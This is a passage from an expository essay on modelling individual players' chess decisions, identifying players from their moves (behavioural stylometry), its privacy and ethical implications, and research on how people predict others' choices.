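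How much a personal embedding adds also depends on the comparison model. Maia-3 receives exact ratings and the last eight positions, which may already reveal some of a player's habits. Maia-2 receives only the current board, so an embedding can add more. History can't fully explain the difference, though, because the Maia models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues used also had access to recent moves. Carlson's test is also the strictest, because it switches between two vectors and changes nothing else.

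Finally, the studies cover different players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found no comparable gain in early attempts to model grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players stay close to the best moves, which gives human-oriented models less of an advantage over ordinary engines. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap between their results. Carlson included opening moves, which probably raised the measured benefit of knowing the player's identity, so leaving them out would widen the gap.

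### Modelling elite players

Historical champions are harder to model because they have thousands of recorded games instead of tens of thousands, and because they calculate deeply. Sogliuzzo and colleagues gave each of their 16 champions a personal embedding in Maia-2, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. In *Modeling Player-Specific Behaviors in Elite Chess*, Sogliuzzo later tested the same approach on 14 of these players and found no gain, with 44.1% accuracy compared with 44.4% for plain Maia-2. A more flexible method, which mixed eight adapters for each player, reached 45.9%. The players had between 2,200 and 5,300 games each, so the limit seems to have been the capacity of a single embedding more than a shortage of data.

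Adding a short search to plain Maia-2 raised accuracy to 47.8%, a bigger gain than any personalisation achieved. MATILDA shows the same pattern for players rated above 3000, where the whole system reduced log loss by 21.9% and the personal vectors reduced it by a further 1.1%. For the strongest players, a reference therefore gains more from modelling calculation than from modelling identity. The effect of search depends on its setup, however, and a different version lowered accuracy to 26.3% in the earlier study by Sogliuzzo and colleagues.

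Sogliuzzo and colleagues proposed an alternative to accuracy: comparing the overall pattern of board changes that a player's moves produce. On this measure, each champion's games were closer to that champion's other games than to anyone else's. But Sogliuzzo later found that the measure did not distinguish players in positions they had all reached. It had largely reflected which positions each player tends to get into. A planner's reference policy instead needs to give the probabilities of a person's moves in whatever position arises.

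Sogliuzzo compared each player's actual choices with the model's probabilities in the 154 positions that all 14 players had reached, presumably in the opening. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 here, was 0.41 for plain Maia-2, 0.38 with personal embeddings and 0.20 with adapters. The adapters therefore captured opening preferences fairly well, even though they improved accuracy over whole games by only 1.5 points.

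### Do individual models work against new opponents?

A planner with an individual reference will meet situations that the person never faced, including new opponents and partners. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this case with eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna removed every game between any two of the eight, modelled each player from their remaining games, and then had the models play each other. Hanna used a new base network because a published one might have been trained on the removed games.

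Hanna generated 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs and compared them with 1,609 real games. The measure was total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is the share of games that would have to move to a different category for two distributions to match. The categories were either results (a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw) or families of openings.

Hanna compared two ways to personalise the network. Replacing the rating input with a personal vector reduced the distance for results from 0.164 to 0.150 and for openings from 0.554 to 0.537. Using a style vector to adjust the probabilities of the network's top five moves left the distance for results unchanged but reduced the distance for openings from 0.555 to 0.437.

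The second method's improvement in openings depended on matching each model to the right person. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight names, the correct one matched the real openings best. For results, the correct assignment under the same method ranked only 8,096th.

Small samples account for part of the remaining distance. Each pair had between 25 and 131 real games, so even a perfect model would not match their openings exactly. Hanna estimated that chance alone would produce an average distance of 0.381 for the generic models and 0.319 for the personalised ones. Subtracting these leaves roughly 0.174 before personalisation and 0.118 after it, a reduction of about a third. The models also never resigned or agreed a draw, and a filter based on Stockfish removed some of the differences between players along with their weakest moves.

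The personal vectors reduced log loss on individual moves by less than 0.01 nats. So a tiny average improvement can accompany a clear change in behaviour if it is concentrated in a few decisions that shape the rest of the game, such as the choice of opening.

### How consistent are people?

How often people repeat themselves gives an idea of the highest accuracy that a model of them could reach. Suppose someone with an unchanging policy p faces the same choice twice. The probability of the same action both times is

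r = Σ p(a)².

The best possible accuracy is the probability of the person's favourite action, max p(a). This is at least r, the rate at which the person repeats their own choice, and at most √r. For Ann in the three-move position, r is 0.665, so the best possible accuracy must lie between 0.665 and 0.815, and it is in fact 0.80. The repeat rate is therefore a cautious estimate of the best accuracy a model could reach.

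How often a chess player repeats a choice is hard to measure, because most positions after the opening never recur. Surveys are easier to repeat. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and circumstances, and to 58% of items in a personality questionnaire. In five economic games, they made the same choice 53% of the time. Their overall personality scores were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two sessions, so people's general tendencies can be stable even when many of their answers change.

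The wider project used interviews and surveys to build language-model agents of 1,052 people. According to Hanna's summary, the agents matched participants' answers to new survey questions 86% as often as participants matched their own answers two weeks apart. If participants matched their own answers 80% of the time, the agents gave the person's answer about 69% of the time. By the limits above, the highest possible accuracy is then between 80% and 89%, so the agents reached between 77% and 86% of it. This assumes that people's policies stayed the same and that they didn't remember their earlier answers.

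The agents were also far more consistent than the people they imitated. When the researchers ran the interview-based simulations twice, the answers agreed 96% of the time on the social survey and 89% of the time in the economic games. Always giving the most likely answer is a sensible way to maximise accuracy, but a reference policy that did so would hold a planner to a more rigid version of the person than the real one, as would a model run at a low temperature.

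### Changes over time and under pressure

People also change as they learn and age. An individual policy fitted to someone's whole record averages over how they behaved at different times, so it has the same weakness as an average over different people. If Ann had played like Ben for the first half of her record, a model fitted to all of it would lose 0.58 bits per decision when predicting her now.

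Players change over time, and the chess studies mostly limit this problem through their choice of data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues selected players with steady ratings and got similar results on games from the month after the training period. This suggests that the models stay accurate for a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether they would for someone who is improving quickly. The Maia4All researchers used prototype games from a single year because strength and style change. Omi and colleagues found that vectors from separate parts of one player's record were much more alike than vectors from different players, but each part contained games from a wide range of dates, so this doesn't test for change. Sogliuzzo's models cover entire careers, including 70 years of games by Viktor Korchnoi, which may be one reason they gained so little.

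The benefit of personalizing a model can change within a single game as the player runs short of time. MATILDA's personal vectors reduced log loss by 0.6% when players had more than a minute left, but raised it by 0.3% when they had less than 10 seconds. Carlson concludes that style seems to disappear in a time scramble. A skill-level policy, or a personal one fitted to hurried decisions, might therefore be a better reference for hurried play.

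Using only a player's recent games makes changes in their play less of a problem, but leaves less data. Maia4All's accuracy drops by only 0.4 points when it has 20 games instead of 500, so a developer using it can discard old games with little loss. But fine-tuning a whole network takes thousands of games to show any benefit, and by the time most people have played that many, the earliest may no longer reflect how they play.

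## What does identifying players from their moves show about human-likeness?

Personal chess models correctly predict only a few more moves in every hundred than skill-level models, but that difference is enough to tell hundreds of players apart. Behavioural stylometry, the task of identifying people from their decisions alone, takes its name from the older practice of identifying authors by their writing style. Its results help measure how much of a person's behaviour an average policy leaves out.

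### Running every player's model

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried this with the 400 models they had fine-tuned, one for each player. They ran every model on games by one of the 400 and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. They had not trained the models for this task, and a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. Leaving out 10 half-moves removes each player's first five moves.

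| Unknown games | All moves | Without first 10 half-moves | Without first 30 half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 47 | 11 |
| 30 | 94 | 81 | 26 |
| 100 | 98 | 95 | 55 |

The method needs a personal model of every candidate, usually trained on thousands of games, and must run every model on each game by an unidentified player. That becomes impractical with many thousands of candidates.

### Comparing games as vectors

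*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identifies players by adapting a method for recognising speakers by their voices. One network turns the board before and after each move into 320 numbers. A second network combines a player's moves in one game into a game vector of 512 numbers. The average of a player's game vectors, called the centroid, represents the player.

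Each training step used 20 games from each of 40 players. For every game, the researchers measured how closely its vector pointed in the same direction as each player's centroid. They then adjusted the networks to reduce

loss = −S_own + log Σ_k exp(S_k),

where S_k is the similarity to player k's centroid and S_own is the similarity to the centroid of the player who played the game. This pulls a player's games together and pushes different players' games apart. To identify someone, the researchers computed a centroid from 100 unknown games and found the nearest candidate, whose own centroid came from 100 other games.

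The method needs no further training to add a new candidate. Among 2,844 candidates, using only the moves from about the 15th onward, it identified 86.0% of players it had not trained on and 85.3% of those it had. The next table compares it with a much simpler baseline that records only a player's first five moves in the part of the game under study. All figures are percentages and use 100 unknown games.

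| Candidates | Moves used | Simple baseline | Game vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players | All | 93 | 98 |
| 2,844 Lichess players | From move 15 | 24 | 86 |
| 41,184 Lichess players | From move 15 | 8 | 54 |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | All | 65 | 55 |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | From move 15 | 4 | 31 |

Game vectors can't be used to generate moves, but the style vectors of Omi and colleagues can be used both to generate moves and to identify players. To identify a player, the researchers fitted a new style vector to 100 of the player's games and found the most similar stored vector. This identified 94.4% of 10,000 chess players from among 47,864 candidates. When the shared parameters were learned from only 400 other players, the method still identified 87.6% of 10,000 new players, with those same 10,000 as the candidates. In Rocket League, it identified 86.7% of 1,000 players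 from among 2,000 candidates, so players have recognisable individual habits outside chess too.

Far fewer games can be enough to identify a player. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, the network that matches new players to prototype players picked the right one of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games, excluding the first 10 half-moves. The candidates were the prototype players, whom the network had already learned to tell apart.

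### Memorised openings

The simple baseline scored 93% on whole games, so most of the near-perfect results could come from openings that players repeat from memory. Openings can also identify players in Go. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports identifying 200 Go players from only the first 10 moves of each game. With 100 games per player, its own method reached 97.0% accuracy and an improved version of the game-vector method reached 98.5%. With five games per player, the improved game-vector method reached only 46.5%.

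Leaving out the opening moves doesn't remove all traces of the opening, because the position at move 15 still depends on how the game began. In the game-vector study, a map of high-ranked players' vectors made only from later moves still grouped the players by their favourite first moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. The centroids of a player's two sets of games were on average as far apart as the centroids of different people.

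Training without openings showed their importance even more clearly. A version trained only on moves from the 15th onward identified 39% of 232 players, whereas the main version identified 99%. The main version had probably learned to recognise the later consequences of particular openings. The board-change measure that Sogliuzzo and colleagues used for historical champions has a similar problem, because champions from the same era tended to resemble each other on it. Some of what looks like personal style may therefore be the fashion of the time.

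A reference policy has to describe what someone does in a given position, so knowing which positions they tend to reach is not enough. Running every player's model comes closer to testing this because it checks each prediction in the position that arose. Using the same 400 players and 100 games from about move 15, that method identified 55% of players, compared with 95% for game vectors. The gap may be partly due to the vectors using the positions themselves as evidence. It is probably also partly due to the method counting correct predictions, which ignores how much probability each model gave to the move played.

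Even 55% is 220 times the rate of a random guess. This is good evidence that people make recognisable choices beyond their memorised openings, although each personal model was also trained more on the kinds of position its player usually reaches.

### Skill and style

Players in a large pool of mixed ability might be easy to identify mainly because their skill differs. To check this, the game-vector study repeated the test within bands of 100 rating points, again from about move 15. Accuracy was 98.8% among 162 players rated 1500 to 1599 and 92.5%, the lowest of any band, among 522 players rated 1900 to 1999. These results are about as good as the 95% for 400 players of mixed ratings, so differences in skill can't explain most of the success.

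How well someone plays is also a poor guide to who they are. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how much each move worsened the player's position, according to a chess engine. It identified the correct player among the 400 at most 1.4% of the time. A better classifier might extract more from move quality, but the comparison suggests that players are much easier to identify by which moves they choose than by how good those moves are.

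Mistakes can be distinctive too. The researchers kept only the moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which were about 35% of the total. Running every player's model on these moves alone identified players with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for all moves. The difference is only two or three players out of 400, so it is weak evidence that mistakes are more revealing than other moves. But the result does show that players' mistakes alone are enough to identify nearly all of them. This fits the fact that many players will find the same good move, while a position usually offers several bad ones.

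High-ranked players are harder to tell apart. The game-vector system identified them with 31% accuracy from move 15, which is still impressive because it had learned only from amateurs and half of the high-ranked players came from a different website. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the list of candidates lowered accuracy only to 30%. The system therefore rarely confused a top player with an amateur, but often confused top players with one another. On whole games, the simple openings baseline did better than the game-vector system, which suggests that much of what distinguishes top players is their choice of openings.

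### How a small edge becomes near-certainty

Suppose a personal model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's. A single move then gives almost no evidence about which of two players made it. But over 3,500 moves, or roughly 100 games without the openings, the right model would make about 1,925 correct predictions and a wrong one about 1,750. If the predictions were independent, the standard deviation of each total would be about 30. The right model would therefore be almost six standard deviations ahead of a typical wrong one, while the highest-scoring of 399 wrong models would usually be only about three above their average.

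McIlroy-Young and colleagues derive a bound on how many moves are enough. Let a wrong model be correct with probability p, which is at least one-half, and the right model with probability p(1 + ε). Place a threshold halfway between their expected totals, at pm(1 + ε/2) correct predictions in m moves. A standard result on sums of independent events, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that any particular wrong model exceeds this threshold to e^(−ε²m/24). When ε is small, the chance that the right model falls below it is no larger. With n models in total, the probability that any of them ends up on the wrong side is therefore at most

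n · e^(−ε²m/24).

To keep this below an acceptable failure rate δ, it is enough to have

m > (24/ε²) · ( ln n + ln(1/δ) ).

For 400 players, an edge from 50% to 55% (ε = 0.1) and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 19,900 moves, or roughly 500 games. (The published calculation uses ln 100 where it should use ln 10.) In practice, 100 games were enough for 95% accuracy, because the bound is conservative by design. The simple model of independent predictions implies more than 95% accuracy from 100 games, but real players are not all equally different, and some pairs have very similar habits.

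The bound also explains why stylometry works so well with large pools. The required number of moves grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 400 candidates to 47,864, 120 times as many, raises it by only 58%. The size of the edge, ε, matters much more. Halving ε quadruples the required number of moves, so identifying players with less distinctive habits takes far longer records.

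Counting correct predictions misses cases where a model gives a move more probability without making it the top choice. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) instead compares each expert model's log loss on games by its own chess master with its log loss on games by the others. Hanna did much the same with eight elite players. In one version, the right player's vector gave the lowest log loss for all eight, but its average lead over the wrong vectors was only 0.0044 nats per move. Over the roughly 5,900 test positions per player, that adds up to about 26 nats, or odds of more than 100 billion to one in favor of the right player if each move were independent evidence. The real odds are lower because moves in the same game are related, but a negligible lead on each move can still be enough to identify the player over thousands of moves.

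### Why averaging costs exactly what identification gains

The loss from expecting an average policy and the evidence that moves provide about identity turn out to be the same quantity. Suppose a forecaster thinks that person i is playing with probability w_i. After seeing action a, Bayes' rule changes this to

P(i | a) = w_i · p_i(a) / m(a),

where p_i is the person's policy and m is the average policy. The action has multiplied the person's probability by p_i(a)/m(a). Taking logarithms gives

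log( P(i | a) / w_i ) = log( 1/m(a) ) − log( 1/p_i(a) ).

The left side is the evidence the action provides that the player is person i. The right side is the surprise of someone who expected the average, minus the surprise of someone who expected person i. The two sides are equal for every action.

In the three-move position, an exchange by Ann has a surprise of 1.23 bits under the average policy and 0.32 bits under her own, a difference of 0.91 bits. The exchange also raises the probability that Ann is playing from 0.50 to 0.94, a factor of 1.88, whose base-2 logarithm is also 0.91. If Ann makes one of her rare attacks instead, the average policy predicts the move better than her own policy by 3.09 bits, and the attack provides 3.09 bits of evidence that Ann is not the player.

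Averaging log₂(p_i/m) over all of a person's actions gives KL(p_i‖m), and averaging that over everyone gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.58 bits for Ann and Ben. If moves carried no information about who made them, the average policy would predict each person's moves as well as that person's own policy would. So people whom the average policy describes badly must be easy to identify, given enough moves.

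As a rough estimate from the published chess figures, the personal models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues lowered log loss by about 0.20 bits per move outside the opening, compared with Maia 1900. If the published figures are perplexities, as labelled, the estimate is 0.14 bits.

Ten games without the first five moves by each player gave only 47% accuracy, although by the following estimate one or two games should be enough. Singling out one of 400 equally likely players takes log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits, which is about 61 moves at 0.14 bits per move or about 43 at 0.20 bits.

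One reason for the mismatch is that the measured difference is not exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If r is the comparison model and p̂_i is the trained model of person i, then

measured difference = JS + KL(m‖r) − Σ_i w_i · KL(p_i‖p̂_i).

The middle term is the error from using Maia 1900 in place of the true average of the 400 players. It inflates the estimate, especially since many of those players were rated well below 1900. The last term is the error of the personal models, which lowers the estimate. *Learning to Imitate with Less* uses a comparison model that is given the player's rating, which removes most of the effect of skill. With about 2,500 games per player, perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.19, a gain of 0.11 bits per move.

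Hanna's results show that some of the apparent gain from personalising a model may have nothing to do with the player's identity. In the same version as before, the player's own vector lowered log loss by 0.0068 nats compared with the generic model, but a vector from one of the other seven players still lowered it by 0.0024 nats on average. More than a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which of the eight was playing.

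Evidence from different moves also overlaps. Once a game has shown that a player likes a certain type of position, further moves of the same kind add little information. The 8.6-bit requirement is also only an average, so an unlucky sample of moves can point to the wrong person.

Identification results give a separate lower limit on how much information moves carry about who played them. Fano's inequality implies that any method that picks the right person out of 1,100 89% of the time must use at least 8.5 bits of information about who they are. The prototype-matching network achieved this with about 800 moves, an average of at least 0.01 bits per move, including whatever the positions revealed about earlier choices. The true figure for amateurs could be many times higher, because this bound does not count evidence beyond what identification needs.

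### Matching people in general but nobody in particular

By any of these estimates, individuality accounts for a small part of the uncertainty in a chess move. A good skill-level model has a log loss of around 2 bits per move, and most of that would remain even if the model were given the player's identity. A policy can therefore look very human on any one move and still have a combination of habits that no person has.

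Suppose an agent draws every move from the average of Ann's and Ben's policies, and an observer who knows both that average and Ann's policy tries to tell whether Ann is playing. Each move provides 0.92 bits of evidence against Ann on average, so ten moves typically give odds of about 600 to 1 against her. By symmetry, the same moves would be equally strong evidence against Ben. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest a practical version of this test: if none of the personal models predicts a set of games well enough, the games probably came from someone outside the group.

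A developer could use stylometry to check whether a planner with an individual reference policy has kept the person's habits. A failed match wouldn't necessarily mean the planner had lost those habits, because it is supposed to depart from the person's play when it finds a much better move. Tests at several penalty weights would show how quickly the resemblance disappears as the penalty is lowered.

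Matching a model to the right player would not prove that it imitates that player accurately. The best personal models in the 400-player study identified their players almost perfectly from 100 games, yet mispredicted more than 40% of their moves. A few reliable differences from other players are enough to identify someone, but a reference policy needs suitable probabilities for every move, including those that everyone would play.

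The evidence that players' habits persist is also more limited than the high scores suggest. Most of these studies divided each player's games at random, so the known and unknown games came from the same period. The results show that players have stable habits across many games and opponents, but not that they keep these habits for years.

### Privacy

People who play under a false name may not realise that their moves can identify them. In the game-vector study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that someone could link a player's anonymous account to their main one, perhaps exposing ideas the player is testing or when they are online. They consider this fairly harmless in chess, but the method could also work on records such as driving or phone locations, where the harm could be much more serious. They also note that losing anonymity often harms marginalised people most.

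A player could make identification harder by using different openings on a second account. This takes effort, and the player may still be identifiable from later moves.

The equation for identity evidence implies a conflict between accuracy and anonymity in a reference policy. A reference can only predict Ann better than the average does by giving more probability to the actions that distinguish her from other people. Removing her name from the file doesn't make the reference anonymous, because anyone who can query the model could compare its choices with public records, and anyone who watches the planner for long enough might recognise her habits in its actions. A skill-level reference exposes much less, because it mainly reveals how people at one level play.

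### Models that imitate a named person

In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) examine the ethics of models that simulate how a specific person would act in new situations. They distinguish the target, whom the model imitates, from the people who create, operate or interact with the model. These can all be different people, so the target may have no control over the model or not even know it exists.

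One use for a model of a particular player is to prepare for a game against them. Chess players already study their opponents' past games, but a model can also respond to positions the opponent has never faced, and the person preparing can take back moves and try again repeatedly. A strong engine could also search the model for weaknesses that person would never have thought to test. It is an open question whether this works better than ordinary preparation, but if it does, players without such models would be at a disadvantage.

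The concerns are greater outside competitive games. A job applicant could rehearse with a model of the interviewer until they found the most persuasive answers. Normally, finding out how someone reacts means revealing something about yourself, but the model removes that risk for the applicant and not for the interviewer. *Mimetic Models* argues that consent can matter even if all the training data was public, because the person being modeled may never have expected anyone to use it this way.

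Operators might also use a model to replace the person it imitates. A tutoring company could use a model to fill in for a popular tutor who is ill, then decide that it no longer needs the tutor. This threatens people whose value lies in being hard to replace, whereas automation usually threatens people who do interchangeable work.

A model that imitates a person can also damage that person's reputation, and greater accuracy can make this worse. People tend to blame a crude imitation's obvious errors on the software, but they may take a convincing imitation's unusual action as evidence of what the person is really like. This is a particular problem for human-regularised planning, which deliberately departs from the person's behaviour. With Ann as the reference and a penalty weight of 0.1, the planner attacks 98% of the time in the three-move position, whereas Ann attacks 5% of the time, so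 it would be false to describe the planner's play as hers.

Consent is simpler when people commission models of themselves, such as when an overseer agrees to serve as the reference for a planner they will supervise. But the model would still reflect the overseer's characteristic mistakes, and someone else could use it to find situations the overseer is likely to misjudge. The overseer therefore has reason to care who can query the model, as well as what the planner does with it.

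## Whose actions can a person predict best?

The forecasters in most chess studies are neural networks trained on millions of games. A human overseer has seen far fewer games and may forecast differently, for example by imagining what they would do in the same position. There are three plausible hypotheses about whom a person predicts best. Under the similarity hypothesis, people best predict those who act as they do. Under the skill hypothesis, they best predict anyone at or below their own level, because they can't follow the reasoning of someone more skilled. Under the familiarity hypothesis, they best predict the typical member of a group they have often watched.

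The three hypotheses give different answers for a strong chess player who coaches beginners all day. If prediction depends on similarity, the coach should best predict other strong players with the same habits. If it depends on skill, the coach should predict beginners and fellow experts well, but not grandmasters. If it depends on familiarity, the coach should predict beginners best.

"Best" is also ambiguous, because a forecaster's expected log loss, H(p) + KL(p‖q), includes both the entropy of the person's own policy p and the extra loss from forecasting q instead of p. Suppose a beginner picks evenly among four moves. A coach who knows this exactly still loses 2 bits per move. If the coach expects Ann to exchange, attack and wait with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, when the true figures are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the loss is 1.05 bits. The coach predicts Ann's moves more successfully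 than the beginner's, despite having a less accurate picture of how she plays. The three hypotheses concern the KL term, which depends on the forecaster, but most experiments report only overall accuracy.

### Predicting one's own movements

People act more like themselves than like anyone else, so having them predict their own recorded actions is the most favourable test of whether similarity helps prediction. Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, filmed 104 occasional darts players throwing at the upper, middle or lower third of a board. At least a week later, each participant watched clips of their own throws and another person's. The clips stopped just before the dart left the hand, and participants guessed which third it had hit. Participants were paired, and both members of a pair watched the same two videos, so any advantage in predicting one's own throws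 could not be due to one person's throws being easier to read. Participants received no feedback on their guesses.

The researchers measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for pure guessing and rises as people get better at telling two things apart. In the first half of the trials, d′ was 0.59 for participants' own throws and 0.57 for the other person's. In the second half, it was 0.74 and 0.60, or about 64% and 62% correct for an unbiased observer choosing between two neighbouring thirds. The change between halves was a medium-sized effect (Cohen's f = 0.28), but the overall difference between participants' own throws and the other person's was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

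Which parts of the thrower were visible mattered at least as much as who the thrower was. Average d′ was 0.79 for participants who saw the head and body, 0.60 for those who saw the body without the head, and 0.48 for those who saw only the arm.

Knoblich and Flach think people predict a throw partly by simulating it with the same system that plans their own movements, so the simulation matches best when the throw is their own. This advantage may take time to appear because people rarely see themselves from the side. In a handwriting experiment they cite, people predicted their own strokes better than other people's from the start, even when nobody told them whose writing it was.

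Other experiments support a link between acting and predicting. In *An action-incongruent secondary task modulates prediction accuracy in experienced performers*, Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2015) asked experienced and inexperienced darts players to predict throws while doing a second task. The experienced players' accuracy changed when that task was producing force with the right arm, which conflicts with throwing. Conversely, in *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, Ikegami and Ganesh (2017) found that changing darts experts' ability to predict another person's throws affected the experts' own throwing.

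People can also recognise their own movements with few other cues. In *Individual differences and motor planning influence self-recognition of actions* (2024), 73 participants looked for particular movements among animated stick figures. They correctly picked out their own movements 38% of the time, and movements they had only watched someone else make 23% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

These results are about movement. The darts players judged where a throw would land, not which of several plans someone would choose. The experiments also compared predicting oneself with predicting another person, but didn't measure how similar the two people were. They therefore don't show that people predict a stranger with a similar throwing style better than one with a different style, which would have to be true for the similarity hypothesis to apply to other people.

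### Projecting one's own choices onto others

Research on attitudes and everyday decisions comes closer to that question. People who make a choice tend to rate it as more common than people who reject it do. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency in *The False Consensus Effect* and tested it in four studies. In one, they asked students to walk around carrying an advertising sign. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, those who agreed and those who refused each expected a clear majority to choose as they had, so at least one group was wrong.

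According to FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect*, a 1985 meta-analysis did not find a larger effect when people made their own choice before estimating what others would do. The effect should be larger in that case if people inflate the popularity of their choice to make themselves look normal.

Yet projection need not be irrational. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended it with a Bayesian argument. Let x be the share of people who would carry the sign, and suppose someone has no idea what x is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That person then agrees to carry it. Their own decision is one observation from the population, and by Bayes' rule the expected share becomes

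E[x | agreed] = ∫ x² dx / ∫ x dx = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Someone who refuses should by the same reasoning expect two-thirds of people to refuse. Both expect a majority on their side, and both have used their evidence correctly. On average over the possible values of x, this reduces the mean squared error of the estimate by a third, compared with always guessing one-half.

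The estimate becomes an error when people neglect other evidence they have. In an example from SPSP, 30% of the students in a sample believed that technologically advanced aliens exist. The believers thought about 60% of their peers agreed, which is close to the two-thirds that would be reasonable if they had never heard anyone else's opinion. If a student has heard from n randomly chosen peers, of whom k believe, the same calculation gives an expected share of (k + 2)/(n + 3) for a believer and (k + 1)/(n + 3) for a sceptic. With 20 peers, six of them believers, the estimates should be 35% and 30%. People should therefore give their own view little weight when they know a group well. SPSP reports that neither teaching people about the effect nor paying them for accuracy seems to remove it.

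Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, found that projecting one's own attitudes onto other people often makes predictions about them more accurate, contrary to the standard assumption. Most people hold the more popular view on most questions, so their own answers are a fairly good guide to which views are popular. Projection helps people with unusual views less, and can make their predictions worse.

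The same is true of Ann in the three-move position. Suppose she projects, expecting everyone to play as she does. If nine players in ten have her policy and the tenth has Ben's, her mean log loss is 1.18 bits, barely worse than the 1.12 bits she would get by using the population's average policy. If only half the players share her policy, her loss is 2.38 bits, compared with 1.46 for the average policy. If only one in ten does, her loss is 3.58 bits. How well projection works therefore depends on how typical the forecaster is, which forecasters are poorly placed to judge.

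Projection also carries over any mistakes people make about themselves. *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005) concludes from two experiments that people forecast others' decisions in an emotional situation by first predicting what they would do themselves, then adjusting for how they think others differ. Someone who underestimates how much embarrassment would affect them will therefore tend to underestimate its effect on others.

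### Does knowing more help in predicting those who know less?

The skill hypothesis seems reasonable for players weaker than the forecaster, since strong players were once weak themselves, but knowledge can make it harder to predict people who lack it. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying. They went through the list three times. The true percentages came from a separate group of 100 students from the same pool, who averaged 44% correct.

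By the third round, participants' own scores had risen from 43% to 88%, but their estimates for others had become slightly worse. They now overestimated the other students by 12 percentage points, up from 9. They also became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. The correlation between estimated and true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49, a small to medium effect (Cohen's d of 0.34).

Tullis and Feder's analysis suggests that the problem was the loss of a useful clue, rather than an inability to set aside what one knows. At first, whether a participant could answer a question, and how quickly, was a good clue to its difficulty for others. Once participants knew nearly all the answers, it no longer helped. They sensibly relied on it less, but had nothing better to replace it. By analogy, a chess master who sees a simple tactic instantly may have no sense of whether a beginner would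 miss it.

The curse isn't inevitable, and some knowledge helps. In a second experiment, participants distinguished easy from hard questions better when they were shown the answers. In a third, they no longer had to answer each question before estimating, and repeated study didn't measurably reduce either kind of accuracy. The harm therefore came from answering each question before estimating, and perhaps from learning the material until their own difficulty with a question was no longer informative.

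Pamela Hinds's 1999 experiment on mobile phones is a well-known example of experts misjudging novices. According to OpenSesame, a training company, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated how long a beginner would take to do basic tasks. In another second-hand account, experts overestimated the time, so Tullis and Feder's experiments are more reliable evidence. However, those experiments measure judgements of what people know, and a chess player's next move depends on more than knowledge.

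The chess engine Stockfish is an extreme case. It is far stronger than any person, yet it matched human moves much less often than the Maia models did. Being able to find a better move than a player would is not enough to predict which move the player will make.

### Models of shallower reasoners

Level-k models in game theory are a formal version of the skill hypothesis. A level-0 player acts without thinking about anyone else, for instance at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a standard example, a large group of people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players choose about 33 and level-2 players about 22.

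Cognitive hierarchy models allow a player to expect a mixture of lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, a level-k player believes that the share is

g_k(h) = f(h) / ( f(0) + … + f(k − 1) ), for h below k,

and zero for level k and above. Suppose 20% of the group are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. A level-2 player ignores the last two groups and expects an average of 38.9. A level-3 player expects 34.6. The true average is 33.4, so the deeper reasoner forecasts better, but both guess too high because neither allows for anyone as sophisticated as themselves.

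These models therefore imply that people predict shallower reasoners well and their equals badly, which contradicts the similarity hypothesis. But this is an assumption of the models. Researchers can use them to explain people's choices without asking those people what they expect others to do.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules, and had 302 people play some of them for the first time. Another 314 people, who had not played, watched recordings of games that paused at 249 different positions and assigned probabilities to the possible next moves.

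The researchers compared these forecasts with two models of a player. The simpler one looks one move ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and chooses with some randomness. The "expert" model searches about five moves ahead and uses a more refined scoring rule. In total variation distance, the simple model's probabilities were closer to people's forecasts than the expert model's by 0.15, and closer than a uniform guess by 0.09. The expert model was therefore further from people's forecasts than a uniform guess was.

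One reason is that when deep search shows a player will lose whatever they do, the expert model rates the moves almost equally and spreads its probability widely among them. People, however, expect the player to keep blocking the most visible threat.

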